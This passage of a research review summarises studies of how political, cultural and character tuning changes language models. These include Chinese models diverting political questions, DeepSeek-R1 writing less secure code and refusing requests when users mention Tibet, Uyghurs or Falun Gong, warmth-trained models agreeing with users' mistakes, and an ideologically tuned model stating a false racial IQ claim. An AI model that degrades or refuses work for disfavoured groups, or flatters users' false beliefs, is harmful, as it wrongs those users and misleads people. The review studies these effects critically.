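CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers these answers, whichever country the question names. Kimi diverted 69% of questions about political opposition, and DeepSeek 19%. But all four models gave clean answers to questions about cuisine, geography, history and education. The effect therefore spreads from Chinese politics to other countries' politics, but not to unrelated subjects in general.

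In English, the Taiwan question alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14% and about half of GLM's 8%. Since Taiwan is a central concern of Chinese censorship, these two models show little spillover in English. However, even an answer about Taiwanese food could include a political statement. Qwen's answer introduced the cuisine with the statement that the island is an inalienable part of China.

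The scores don't measure accuracy. An answer full of mistakes about Estonia would score 0 if it left China out, and a diverted answer could be entirely true but useless to someone who had asked about Estonia. The test included no Western models for comparison, and each model got each question only once per language. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. CEIAS thinks China's regulations are the likely cause, since providers must show that their models handle politically sensitive topics acceptably, but the experiment can't separate the effects of tuning from those of training text or a host's instructions.

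### Sensitive words and insecure code

Computer code is much further from politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity vendor CrowdStrike, reports that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. The company's researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, described the customer in 121 different wordings, and ran every combination five times on a copy of the model without DeepSeek's own filters.

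With no added description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which the company describes as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

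CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggests emergent misalignment. Training in the party's values may have led the model to associate these groups with negative traits and so do worse work for them. A smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, often showed the same biases more strongly, even though its original training text had not come from DeepSeek. This is consistent with an effect of tuning.

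The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The Tibet prompt added both a place and a type of customer, so it should be compared with a prompt for an industrial control system somewhere else, but the company gives no rate for that. With 121 wordings and only 250 programs for each, chance alone could make the worst wording look about six points worse than the baseline. Chance less easily explains why several of the significant increases involved groups and places that Chinese censors treat as sensitive.

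A language model judged the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's 91% of the time in a sample of 85 programs. Lawfare and CEIAS repeat the company's findings without retesting them. An independent test would be worthwhile, partly because the company has a commercial interest in security risks. Anyone with enough computing power can run one, since the model is open.

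### Training models to be warm

The best controlled evidence that tuning a model's character can damage its accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study of friendliness published in *Nature*. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers.

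Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The increase was larger when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or stated a wrong belief (11 points).

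To check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates changed by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease. The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, but this result makes fine-tuning itself an unlikely cause. Warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the increase in errors, which was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

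Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed in four of the five models, but the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points. The warm models had therefore mostly kept their knowledge but used it less reliably when answering in their own words. A culturally tuned model could have the same problem even if its MMLU score is unchanged, as Lee and colleagues found after training models to prefer local foods and names.

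The study offers only an analogy for tuning toward national values. Warmth has an obvious connection to accuracy, because friendly speakers may avoid contradicting people and the training data may contain many examples of this, but a preference for federalism or large families has no such connection. The analogy is closest for tuning that teaches manners. A model trained to protect a user's dignity and avoid open disagreement might make the same mistakes as the warm models, while one trained on a blunter culture's manners might resemble the cold models. The study did not measure calibration, so it is unknown whether the warm models became less confident when they agreed with a user's mistake.

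### How tuning one value moves others

Value tuning can also change values that the developer didn't mean to change. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) built 29,568 examples of social situations, each with an action that supports or violates some value. They had four models rate the actions before and after pushing the models to value security more, or to value power, stimulation or hedonism less. They mostly did this with prompts, but they also trained one small Qwen model with example answers and with DPO.

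For every example, they recorded how far each of ten broad values had moved. They then calculated $R_{uw}$, the rank correlation between the movements of two values $u$ and $w$, and combined these correlations into one score for the whole system of values $V$:

$$\mathrm{nVAT}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u\neq w}R_{uw}^{2}}$$

The published formula also includes each value's correlation with itself, which would make every score at least 1. The reported scores are between 0.09 and 0.16, so the calculation must have left out these self-correlations, as the version above does. With ten values, the score is then three times the typical correlation, so the typical correlation is only 0.03 to 0.05. This suggests that the values moved together only weakly, although Chen and Shen emphasize that the pattern was systematic, with conformity, tradition and security often the most strongly correlated with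 the others.

*Value Alignment Tax* measures unintended shifts in a model's other values when developers tune one of them. It doesn't measure factual accuracy, and these shifts could occur without the model getting any facts wrong. The result is still a reason for developers to test more than the value they set out to change.

### Ideological tuning and unrelated facts

Few studies tune a model toward an ideology or religion and then test its knowledge of science or other general subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come closest. They tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The tuned models' answers shifted in the same direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on everyday choices such as food. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift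 averaged 0.186 to the right and 0.168 to the left, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 in the smaller Gemma-3 12B.

Most of these questions concern opinions, but some answers contained factual claims. In reply to a leading question, one version tuned on right-leaning economics produced the claim that genes explain 70–80% of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. The evidence does not support this. The original model's answer had been dismissive. This is one example that the researchers selected, so it shows that tuning on economics can lead to a false statement about genetics, but not how often this happens.

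They also tuned models on 100 questions about food safety. One version learned scientifically accurate answers, another learned the same content in the tone of a wellness magazine, and another learned pseudoscience. A language model then scored the tuned models' answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

| Subject | Original model | Change: accurate | Change: accurate, wellness tone | Change: pseudoscience |
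|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The wellness tone raised the score for science slightly less than it raised the score for control questions, where credulity should hardly matter, so the judge was probably reacting partly to the tone itself. A separate test gives better evidence of harm. When users described dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, the wellness version 0.58 and the pseudoscience version 0.10. The wellness version had learned no false facts about food, yet it became more likely to go along with false beliefs about other things, much as the warm models did.

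Graham and colleagues also found that showing the original model five of the training examples in a prompt often revealed which way training would shift its answers, though usually not the full size of the shift. A developer can therefore check for a likely shift with little effort before training. Adding an equal amount of general-purpose data to the training set roughly halved the left-leaning model's shift. It reduced the right-leaning model's shift by more, leaving a significant change in only two of ten categories.

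Other results suggest that political content doesn't always matter this much. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on political questionnaires, but that the effect of strongly political training text did not differ from that of the control text. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues trained models to treat matching topics from opposing political sides alike, which preserved the models' overall helpfulness. This suggests that politically motivated tuning need not make a model worse in general, although helpfulness is not the same as accuracy.

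Graham and colleagues report only one test of unrelated ability, school mathematics. Scores stayed within one point of the original model's for every version except the one trained on pseudoscience, which lost 16.2 points. Mathematics is a poor test for ideological damage because its answers rarely bear on anyone's politics. The researchers have released their training data, including right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. Anyone could tune three copies of an open model, one on each set of answers, and compare their accuracy and confidence on climate science, medicine and history.
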